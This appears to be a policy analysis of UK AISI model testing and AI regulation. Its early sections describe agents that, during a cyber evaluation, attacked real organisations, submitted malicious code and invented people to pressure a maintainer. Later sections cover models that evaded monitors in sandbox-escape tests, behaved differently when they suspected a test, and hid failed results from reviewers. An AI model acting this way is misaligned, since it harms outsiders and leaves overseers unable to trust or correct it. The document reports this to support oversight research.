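According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave them open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10 runs, or about one in five of the 43 in which it was tested, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

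In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI accepted part of the blame. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough. Faulty instructions don't fully explain the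 behaviour, because the agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI then investigated the model's reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without an internet connection. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even after 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped and asked the model, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

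The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's clearly invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that let it finish the task. For a government, the more worrying result is that the model's actions didn't match its answers. An institute that tested the model only by asking questions would have recorded the right answer and missed the behavior that contradicted it.

Anthropic reached a similar view, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). eWeek reported that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. In September, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to uncertainty after recent incidents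 in cyber evaluations.

AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, and it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes were sensible, but they may make a model look less capable than it is, because a real attacker can use the whole internet and the tested model can reach only a few approved sites. July was also not the only warning about containment. In another evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, UK AISI found that a model had run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems.

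### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that, in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This account comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

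AISI's alignment tests place a model in a simulated job and record what it does there. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model works as a research assistant inside a frontier lab and has chances to sabotage safety research. To measure whether the model is aware of the test, testers search its reasoning for suspicions it raised unprompted and ask it directly what it thinks is going on.

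The 96% figure counts runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested. It doesn't show that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently as a result. It is hard to tell whether its behaviour changed, because almost no runs remain for comparison. In 300 runs, a model that raised the possibility 96% of the time would not raise it in 12. If it behaved perfectly in all 12, its true rate of misbehaviour when it suspected nothing could still be as high as 22%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 12 runs because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns, a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it.

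Experimental evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding thoughts about being in a test to its reasoning reduced it.

Apparent progress is hard to interpret when models may recognise that they are being tested. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios around the same temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, in none. By the rule of three, zero attempts across 100 distinct scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of 3%. Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models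 suspected one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from better training or better detection of tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains it.

The choice of test matters just as much. In Anthropic's own simulations, according to eWeek, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic measured different things, so their figures needn't match, but a minister who saw only AISI's would think the problem almost solved and would not conclude that from Anthropic's alone.

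Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose contributors include AISI staff, notes that a model may misbehave because it has recognised that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were made up. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise against ignoring such behaviour, because in July Mythos 5 had also described real targets as part of the exercise.

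Labs' own measurements leave a similar gap. Anthropic scores how much internal signs of test awareness appear to affect a model's behavior. Mythos 5.2 reached the level that indicates a real effect in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers almost no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A government would need that estimate to correct the test results.

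The written reasoning that testers check for signs of suspicion is also becoming less informative. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest protections, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to take part in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind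 these results, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and check whether they have succeeded. The developers of a model called Beam compared how often it mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. Similar rates suggest that the evaluations don't stand out to the model. An institute can't make this comparison alone, because only the lab has the records of ordinary use. With access to a model's internal workings, researchers can also look for signs that it is aware of being tested, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) expects this awareness to become harder to detect as models become more capable, so testers may need such access more in future.

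### Short tests of a changing product

Outside testers usually get a few weeks at most with a model before its release, and AISI got no time with Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The model's system card is dated 1 September, and news that Washington had dropped its objection came on 11 October, so AISI was probably without access for about 40 days, more than twice the 17 days usually given.

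As models take on longer tasks, an institute can also run fewer trials in a fixed period. Suppose it has ten days and can run 30 agents at once. If each task takes an hour, it can complete 7,200 runs, and seeing no failures would rule out failure rates above about 0.04%. If each task takes two days, it can complete only 150 runs, and seeing no failures would rule out only rates above 2%. More computers would help, as would earlier notice or the kind of standing access between launches that AISI had when it worked on OpenAI's safeguards.

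Timing is another problem because a lab's own staff may use a model for weeks before an outside tester sees it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before giving its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only during later internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that known kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. If that is right, a test timed for public release starts after the greater risk has begun.

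The model can also change after the test. AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later it tested a newer version, which solved a cyber range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). By the middle of May, an official relying on the April results would have been wrong about what the model could do, even if part of the change was luck. A model that can solve a range in a quarter of its attempts still has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing ten times in a row.

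Customers also change what a model can do by giving it new tools or better instructions, and they don't tell AISI. Institutes could address some of this by testing models after events such as the start of wide internal use or a major update, as well as at launch. The Institute for Security and Technology wants oversight to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual rollouts, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. AI security institutes would then depend even more on records that only the labs hold.

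### What a government must take on trust

An institute with access to a model can check some of what a lab tells it, but has no independent way to check much of the rest.

| What a government wants to know | How an institute could check |
|---|---|
| Can the model help with a particular attack? | Try it |
| Did the lab fix a weakness? | Repeat the attack |
| Is the released model the one it tested? | Give both the same tasks and compare the answers, which may miss small changes |
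| How did the lab train the model? | Take the lab's word |
| Which unreleased models do staff use, and for what? | Take the lab's word |
| Have there been incidents the lab hasn't reported? | Take the lab's word, unless a victim comes forward |

In AISI's study of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full reasoning and worked closely with Anthropic. They suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks even when it overstepped its bounds, but they had only indirect evidence because they lacked details of the training. A government that wants to know whether the next model will have the same fault needs those details more than another test of the old model.

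A lab may also fail to disclose something because it doesn't know about it. Anthropic's first search for cases of unauthorised access missed a set of records. The company found the gap in August while preparing files for METR, the non-profit evaluator. The missed records contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It published all this voluntarily, but it found the fourth case only because it was collecting evidence for an outsider. A lab that nobody asks for evidence has less reason to check its records again.

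Outsiders may not be able to tell a full account from a selective one. Redactions, like those in Anthropic's risk report, show readers that something is missing, but there is no such sign when a lab never mentions a subject. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five things that every lab should report about how far outsiders can rely on a model's written reasoning. Each has already been disclosed by at least one leading developer, so a lab that leaves one out can't easily say that reporting it is impossible. Because the figures come largely from developers' own tests, the paper also calls for an audit across several labs, possibly by evaluators working inside them. An institute could also ask for the complete records from a few randomly chosen weeks, so that the lab doesn't decide which weeks the institute sees.

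### From finding to decision

An institute that finds a danger can tell the lab and warn ministers, but neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a release. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its launch and found that the model could often evade a monitor that earlier models had seldom evaded. Anthropic had published the model's system card by 12 November, and AISI published its figures on 2 December. Whether AISI advised Anthropic to wait is not public. It may not have, since the evasions happened in a deliberately weak simulation with the model's safeguards off, and the model refused most of the time.

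Most real findings are probably like this one, worrying but open to argument. The lab has announced a release date and has customers waiting, and the institute's evidence is a percentage from a simulation that the model may have recognised as one. The lab can reasonably reply that the result might not carry over to real use, and the institute can't prove that it will. If nobody has agreed beforehand what counts as too dangerous, the lab gets its way because it doesn't need permission to release the model.

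AISI and a lab could settle part of the argument before testing starts by writing down which results would delay a launch, and for how long. For example, they might agree that if a model attacks an outsider in more than 1% of runs, the lab will hold it back until a second round of tests finds no attacks. The second round would need at least 300 independent runs to show that the rate had fallen below 1%, so the lab would have to leave time for them before the launch.

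## Would legal duties to share work better than voluntary agreements?

Even if AISI and a lab agreed in writing which test results would delay a launch, AISI couldn't enforce the agreement. A law could require labs to report certain facts or hand over models for testing, and punish those that refuse. Whether a government would then learn more than it does now depends on what labs already share voluntarily and which labs share nothing.

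### What goodwill can get, and what it can't

Voluntary sharing can start quickly. AISI was testing models within months of its founding. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Legislators had to add most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared, because the original draft had hardly considered such models.

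Labs also share things that legislators would struggle to list in advance. OpenAI, for example, built special versions of its models when AISI asked for them. Testers who noticed something new could ask about it without waiting for a law to define the risk. Under a legal duty, a company's lawyers are likely to check every answer, and the regulator may get only what it asked for.

The biggest weakness of voluntary agreements is coverage, because the labs that most need outside testing may be the least willing to allow it. In spring 2024, a House of Commons committee reported that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access despite agreeing to it at Bletchley, and bad publicity was the strongest penalty available.

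A legal duty would also be more stable. If British law had required labs to give AISI their models, they would have had a reason to refuse when the White House asked them in September 2026 to hold models back. They would also have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and might have avoided the duty by launching later in Britain. A statute therefore wouldn't have guaranteed access, but a lab that withheld a model would have had to break the law or delay its British launch.

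Finally, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

### Does silence give a lab away?

According to a well-known argument in economics, legal duties to share may be unnecessary because people will assume that a company that stays silent is hiding bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

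Suppose five labs have each tested their safeguards against the same 100 attacks, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of the attacks succeeded. If no lab publishes its result, customers assume each one is average, with 30 successful attacks. The labs with 10 and 20 are better than that, so they publish. Customers now know the three silent labs average 40, which gives the lab with 30 a reason to publish. The last two average 45, so the lab with 40 publishes as well. Only the worst lab is still silent, and customers can infer its result. Economists call this unravelling, and the only law it requires is one against lying.

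It does need several conditions, most of which fail for frontier labs:

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier labs? |
|---|---|
| Firms can stay silent but can't lie | Partly. An institute can check claims about a model it has, but not most claims about training or incidents |
| The audience knows that the firm has the information | Often not. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab ran a test or had a near miss |
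| Disclosure is cheap | No. It can help competitors and attackers, and lead to lawsuits |
| The audience treats silence as bad news and acts on it | Seldom. Customers don't see what a lab tells AISI, and ministers also want the lab's investment |
| Everyone agrees on what counts as good news | No. Skill at hacking alarms a government but attracts some customers |

Even moderate costs can keep many labs from publishing. Suppose labs' results are spread evenly from worst to best, and publishing costs a lab a fifth of the difference in value between the worst product and the best. The worst 40% of labs then do better by staying silent. If publishing costs half that difference, no lab gains by publishing.

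Doubt about whether a lab has run a test has a similar effect, because a lab with bad results can pass for one that never ran it. If publishing is free but only half the labs have test results, the worst 41% of those that have them will stay silent. If 90% have results, that share falls to 24%. A duty to run a test can therefore lead labs to publish more, even if publishing stays voluntary. It would also help with Kolt and colleagues' worry that labs forced to disclose their tests may test less.

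A lab's silence is also uninformative when the lab has an innocent reason for it. Anthropic didn't give Mythos 5.1 to AISI, but nobody could conclude from this that the model was unsafe, because the White House had asked for the delay.

Voluntary disclosure can be incomplete even in much simpler markets. The economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. The low-fat dressings already carried labels, while most of the fattiest ones did not, and those lost market share once labels were required. A model's tendency to deceive its overseers is harder to measure and understand than fat content, so labs would probably withhold more bad news than the dressing makers did.

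The argument gives some support to a modest duty to disclose testing. A law could require every lab to state, when it releases a model, whether a government institute tested it, for how many days, and with or without safeguards. A lab could still decline the test, but customers and journalists would know that it had. Parliament could pass such a law without defining which capabilities are dangerous.

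### Duties in Europe, California and New York

Three jurisdictions have passed laws that impose duties on AI developers. The European Union's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU's 27 member states. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. All three laws use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to determine which developers have the heaviest duties.

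| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, on much the same definition as California's |
| **What** | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents; the model itself if the Commission demands it | A safety framework, a report on each new model, critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework and safety incidents |
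| **To whom** | The AI Office | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **How fast** | Incidents "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal-use summaries normally every three months | Incidents within 72 hours |
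| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Start** | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Only the EU's law gives a government the power AISI lacks. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the API that paying customers use, or deeper access, including to source code. It can fine a company for refusing or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

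For a lab with $40 billion in annual sales, Europe's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of sales. A lab deciding whether to hide something will also consider the chance of being caught. If it puts that chance at one in ten, the expected fine for a single violation is at most $100,000 in California and $120 million in Europe. Embarrassing news before a major launch might cost the lab far more than $100,000, though it would also have to consider the damage to its reputation if the concealment came out.

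California's law is better in one respect, because it explicitly covers models that a lab uses internally. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't require anyone outside the lab to check these assessments, but no British or federal American body has a legal right to ask for as much.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53. Lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, argues that California's choices now will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

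### One hack under two laws

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The hack was an early test of both laws because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and sells in Europe.

Officials concluded that the hack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting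 anybody can easily fall outside all of these categories.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called this gap a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), which it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risks. It also had a commercial reason, since it had already been hurt by disclosing a bad incident, and a stricter law would make its competitors disclose theirs. That is a fair argument for legal duties in general, because a lab loses less by being candid when its competitors have to be candid too.

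OpenAI notified authorities in Europe about the hack, according to GovAI. Anthropic had separately disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. If AISI had found the same documents insufficient, it could only have asked the companies again for more information.

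Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had used them to ask questions but had not announced any findings or fines.

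The AI Act may not cover models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute it. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report gives the opposing view, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

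If the companies win that argument, the EU's strongest powers will apply only once a model goes on sale, not during the weeks before that when the lab's staff are already using it. The Commission might still learn a good deal from its questions, because a possible fine of 3% of turnover gives a company reason to answer carefully even if it thinks the law doesn't apply.

Neither law ensures that anyone learns from an incident. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends that governments make labs report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Near misses are the hardest incidents to collect reports on, because nobody outside the lab knows they happened. GovAI also recommends that labs preserve the relevant records, and that governments try out a "safe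 harbour" to protect those who report early and honestly.

### What aviation does about near misses

Airlines and their regulators have been collecting reports of near misses for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

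The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then set up a scheme for reporting such cases, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA usually doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must immediately notify a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, of any accident, and the board can demand evidence.

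Aviation therefore uses both legal duties and voluntary reporting. The law requires people to report events that are serious and hard to hide, and confidentiality encourages them to report events that only those involved know about.

Voluntary agreements are imperfect, but a new legal duty on AI labs would probably miss many incidents too, because reporting falls short even in aviation, a long-established industry. Australia's transport safety bureau surveyed 149 pilots who fight fires from the air. Of the 91 who had experienced an incident between 2017 and 2022, only 52 (57%) said they had reported it, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB finds major gap in aerial firefighting incident reporting* (2026). Australian law requires many kinds of incident to be reported, although some of these may not have qualified. The lessons from accidents don't always reach others either. Investigators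 publish final reports on only about half of those they examine under international rules, an executive at the airline association IATA told Lampert (2026), in *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*.

AI also differs from aviation in ways that matter here:

- **Anonymity:** NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but removing a lab's name does much less to disguise it.
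- **Evidence:** a crash leaves wreckage and recorders built to survive it. An AI incident may leave only computer logs, which the lab controls and can delete.
- **Who reports:** pilots report to NASA for themselves, and their employers can't stop them. AI labs mostly report as companies, after their lawyers and managers have approved the text.
- **Power to stop:** the FAA certifies an aircraft type before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. No British or federal American body has that power over models in general.

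The difference in who reports may be the easiest to reduce. A government could let engineers report near misses to AISI in confidence and protect them from dismissal for doing so. Engineers often learn of a near miss before the company has decided how to describe it. California's law already protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks.

AISI could do NASA's job of collecting safety reports fairly well, since it understands the technology and can't fine anyone. But pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA might otherwise punish them. Britain has no penalties for frontier labs, so a promise to spare labs from penalties would give them no reason to share information.

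### Britain's missing bill

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out planned laws, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. More than two years later, it has not introduced a bill.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress rather than early access to models. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also criticises large developers' freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their models.

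*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, dealt directly with frontier labs. It found ten gaps in British law, including no statutory power for AISI to obtain models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. It suggested that Britain might need five kinds of measure together, ranging from a general duty on developers to prevent harm to an international convention.

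The government has so far resisted a general AI law. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, it stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham told the Liaison Committee ten days later that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further, and there is still no timetable for a bill. The government also seems divided. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described it as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

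The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is moving through Parliament. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that in October Narayan was planning amendments to tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The same weekend, the minister was preparing a speech arguing that labs could not be left to regulate themselves. But the amendments place the duty on the victim of a breach, so a power company would have to tell the government that an AI agent had broken into its systems, while the lab that built the agent could stay silent. Burnham acknowledged to the Liaison Committee that the bill doesn't fully deal with the wider challenges of AI.

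The strongest practical objection to a British duty is that Britain has little power over the companies. *Guardrails for growth* notes that firms in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The EU avoids this problem by applying its duties to models sold in Europe, and Britain could do the same. However, Britain is a much smaller market, and a lab that disliked the terms could delay releasing its models there.

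Parliament could start by requiring any lab that sells in Britain to send AISI a copy of the incident reports and risk summaries it already has to send to Brussels, California or New York. No lab would delay a launch over this, because it would have no new assessments to write. Ministers wouldn't have to define any thresholds either. AISI would get California's regular summaries of risks from internal use, which none of the published British memoranda provides for. It still wouldn't hear about an incident that falls below all of those governments' reporting thresholds, as the Hugging Face hack did in California.

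A power to demand models would need more careful drafting. If the law required only "access before release", a lab could comply by opening an ordinary account for AISI the evening before. A useful duty would specify the number of days of access and require a version of the model without safeguards. It should also let AISI agree to different terms with a lab that offers something better, so that the legal minimum doesn't become the most any lab will give.

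### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to get an international agreement first. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies from the US in December 2026, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027. He proposed four guardrails on 30 November, the day AISI published its letter to him. As the Prime Minister's Office set them out:

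- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The guardrails on openness and independent checks would turn much of what labs now give AISI voluntarily into an international norm. So far they are only principles, with no deadlines, thresholds or penalties. AISI's technical proposals, due before the G20 meeting in Miami, should show how much detail Britain thinks other countries will accept.

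The G20 works by consensus, so both the US and China would have to agree, which will be difficult. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, according to Butcher, and labs signed his accord on self-regulation only in September. The Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relays a Politico analysis that lists four obstacles: American reservations, China's own ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies. The two powers were already moving further apart at the year's AI summits, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

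Britain could go ahead with a smaller group of countries. The agreement would lack the support of the government with the most influence over the leading labs if the US stayed out, and it would leave out many of the strongest open-weight models if China did. The group could still set conditions for selling models in its members' markets, and if the EU joined, those markets would be large enough for labs to take the conditions seriously.

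Politico draws a comparison with Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 during the financial crisis. At the London summit in April 2009, leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate rules for banks. The board has no power to compel anyone, and each country had to put the agreed standards into its own law. A Manchester Compact would probably work the same way, so Britain would need an AI bill even if the summit succeeded.

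The one advantage of waiting is that Parliament could write the agreed standards into British law once, instead of amending an earlier act to match them. But Burnham has acknowledged that AI is developing so quickly that governments may have to start introducing safeguards before the summit. If ministers wait until after November 2027 to introduce a bill and Parliament takes a year to pass it, AISI will depend on goodwill until at least the end of 2028.

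## Can a government judge the companies it depends on?

As long as AISI depends on the labs' goodwill, it has a reason not to upset them, and so do the ministers it reports to. The argument that this creates a conflict of interest has four steps:

1. Ministers want a lab's investment and services.
2. AISI wants the lab's models before release.
3. The lab can withdraw any of these.
4. Public criticism of the lab could therefore cost the government something it wants, so officials will criticise less than the evidence justifies.

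Regulatory capture occurs when a body that should supervise an industry ends up serving it. AISI isn't a regulator, but it could come under the same pressure.

AISI could withhold criticism of a lab without anyone making a threat or acting dishonestly. Suppose it values a year of early access to the lab's models at 100 points, because of the flaws it expects to find, and values publishing one criticism at 5. If publishing would raise the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 10 points, and a conscientious official would keep quiet. The official would still publish a warning worth 50. If this argument is right, AISI will publish its most alarming findings and leave out many lesser ones.

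### What the evidence supports

The UK government openly wants what the labs offer. Narayan told MPs at a July hearing that most of the focus was on adopting AI and spreading it through the economy (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). When the government introduced AISI in 2023, it said it was determined to seize AI's opportunities for growth and better public services.

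Labs can also withdraw what they offer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused Stargate UK and that, by late September 2026, Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model to AISI. However, neither case shows a lab punishing AISI for a critical finding. OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation for the pause, and the White House had asked labs to hold models back.

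AISI has reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked strangers and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. Anthropic still let AISI test Mythos 5.2 before its November launch. These reports are good evidence that AISI isn't too afraid of the labs to publish serious criticism. They are weaker evidence that it publishes minor criticism, because an institute that suppressed only its minor criticisms would have published these reports too.

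Outsiders can't see what AISI leaves out of its publications. In 2024, MPs proposed naming the labs that had refused it access, which would have embarrassed companies whose cooperation it was still trying to win. In the US, the pressure to withhold findings came from officials, who told CAISI to stop publishing. It is not publicly known whether any lab wanted this.

AISI could check its own records for signs of the problem. It can test open-weight models without a developer's permission, so it could compare the share of bad results it publishes for those models with the share for models that labs give it access to. If it published 80% of the bad results for open-weight models and 40% for the others, dependence might be part of the reason. The comparison should exclude anything an attacker could use, which AISI has good reason to keep secret.

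### Staff who move between labs and government

AISI recruits from the labs, and people also leave government to work for them. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. Two months later George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI to run OpenAI for Countries. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its first agreement with Anthropic, and later joined the company.

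None of these moves shows that anyone did a lab a favour while in office. The concern is that officials who might later want a job at a lab will go easy on it now, especially since the labs pay more than AISI does.

Matt Clifford's case shows how the British government handles such conflicts. Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and had advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, a job that involves dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. Onwurah, writing for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government ever considers a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

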